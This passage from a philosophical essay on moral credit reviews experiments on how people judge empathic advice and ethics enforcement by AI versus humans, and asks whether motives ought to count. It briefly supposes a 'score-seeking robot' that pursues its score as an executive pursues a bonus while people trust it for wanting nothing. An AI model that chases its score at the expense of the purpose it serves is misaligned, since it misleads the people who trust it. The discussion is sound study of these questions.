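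Two experiments from February 2026 make the effect less certain. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) collected 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by humans and half by GPT-4, and gave them labels that were sometimes false. Participants rated the advice for overall quality and three kinds of empathy. One question was almost exactly about motive: whether the author seemed "motivated to engage empathetically with the advisee".

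In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any rating. But the researchers had excluded 288 others who couldn't recall their instructions, so some of those who remained may also have paid little attention to the label. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page. This time the AI label reduced the average rating for quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and for sharing the friend's emotions from 3.41 to 3.08, but it did not significantly reduce the rating for motivation.

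This null result for motivation is weaker than it sounds. Festor and colleagues counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01, and the p-value here was 0.012. In the first experiment, too, all eight averages were 0.04 to 0.22 points lower with the AI label than with the human one. The AI label probably lowered people's opinion of the author's motive slightly, but by much less than one might expect from the earlier research.

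The advice's actual author had a larger effect than its label. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 4.28 for motivation and the human advice 3.93, regardless of the label. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found a similar difference in perceived empathy, with averages of 3.71 for human replies and 4.14 to 4.20 for those of three language models. Participants evidently inferred a caring motive from caring words. As we have seen, that inference is unreliable when a machine has learned those words from people.

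The effects may also differ because Rubin and colleagues asked people about replies to their own troubles, while Festor and colleagues asked them to judge advice to somebody else. A person in distress has more reason to mind whether anyone cares. But the people who imagined receiving help in the study by Li and colleagues cared mainly about the outcome. A rescued swimmer gets most of what he needs by reaching the shore alive, whoever brings him there. Someone who is grieving may want another person to care, and a message can't provide that if nobody does.

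### When having no motive is an advantage

People sometimes trust a machine more because they think it has nothing to gain. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that had put either an AI or a human in charge of making sure they followed ethical rules. In the first study, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy a company's shoes. The average was 4.88 out of 7 when an AI was in charge and 4.53 when a human executive was. A second study found a similar advantage for the AI among 396 students judging companies that sold milk or T-shirts.

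A third study measured suspicion in 299 people, using a story about a bank instead of a shoe company. Participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.02 out of 7 and the human's at 4.36, and this difference accounted for part of the AI's advantage. They had some reason to suspect the human more, because the story said that the company paid its executives according to its profits. The human, like the paid rescuer, could gain money from the act, while the AI was not paid.

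The fourth study varied both the agent and its apparent motive. Half of the 601 participants read that the AI or the human had previously put financial gain before ethical guidelines. The table shows how likely people were to buy the shoes.

| Who enforces the rules | No bad record mentioned | Had put financial gain first |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.85 | 3.49 |
| Human | 4.53 | 3.19 |

Nyilasy and colleagues had expected the bad record to remove the AI's advantage, but it didn't. They think people's distrust of humans is too strong for the warning to change, since participants still suspected the human of worse motives than the AI. People may also prefer an AI for this job for another reason, such as its thoroughness.

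The bad record reduced people's willingness to buy shoes by almost the same amount for the AI (1.36 points) and the human (1.34 points). People seem willing to hold a greedy motive against a machine. But the warning also described past misconduct, so they may simply have expected more misconduct. Willingness to buy shoes is also at best an indirect measure of credit or character.

In the fifth study, 302 people said whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (favouring the human) to 100 (favouring the AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing rules, a slight preference for the human, and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be, a stronger one. In the group that considered enforcing rules, 35% mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the other group.

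Those participants assumed that a machine has no interests of its own. That may be true of the fixed-rule robot, but the score-seeking robot pursues its score as steadily as an executive pursues a bonus. If people trust machines because they think machines want nothing, they will trust the score-seeking robot for a bad reason.

### Do the ratings show whether motives ought to count?

A majority of participants can be wrong about what deserves praise. Zhou Yan could give the same warning, with the same belief that the skier is in danger, and receive less praise because the skier turned out to be safe, which was a matter of luck. If ratings settled how much praise people deserve, what they deserve would depend partly on luck, and most philosophers who write about moral worth would reject that conclusion.

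The effect of an AI label, which Festor and colleagues call a bias, may be a reasonable response to the information the label gives readers about the sender. If the machine doesn't care about the reader and a human would have, the two messages differ in motive even if every word is the same. Preferring the human's message is a mistake only if that difference shouldn't matter, or if the reader is wrong about who cares. The experiments can show that people respond to the difference, but we need a moral argument to decide whether they should.

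Some of the ratings look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that a marketing team could change how people judge a machine by describing it differently. If a company can make its robot seem more praiseworthy without changing anything inside the robot, people's praise is poor evidence of what the robot deserves.

Experiments are more useful for checking what philosophers assume about ordinary opinion. Shepherd argues that supporters of a theory of responsibility should take common judgements seriously and be able to justify departing from them. Gary's participants gave Robovie credit, so anyone who claims that people find it absurd to credit a machine would have to explain that result. Many people also think consciousness matters to credit, which anyone who considers it irrelevant has to explain.

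None of these experiments compared the paid human and the dutiful human with the score-seeking robot and the reason-guided robot. A simple experiment could. Each participant would read about a rescue by one of the four, then say separately whether the act was right, how much praise it earned and what they thought of the rescuer. The experimenter could tell half of the participants that the rescuer would do the same in every other situation, to test whether people care about motives only as a guide to future conduct. If these participants still praised the paid human less than the dutiful one, and the score-seeking robot less than the reason-guided one, they would be treating motives as important in themselves, for machines as well as for humans.

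Such research matters more directly to a utilitarian, who judges praise by its effects. If stories about heroic robots make people give less, as Chen and Huang found, a town council may do more good by using the local paper to praise the technician who maintains a robot rather than the robot itself, even if the robot deserves just as much praise.
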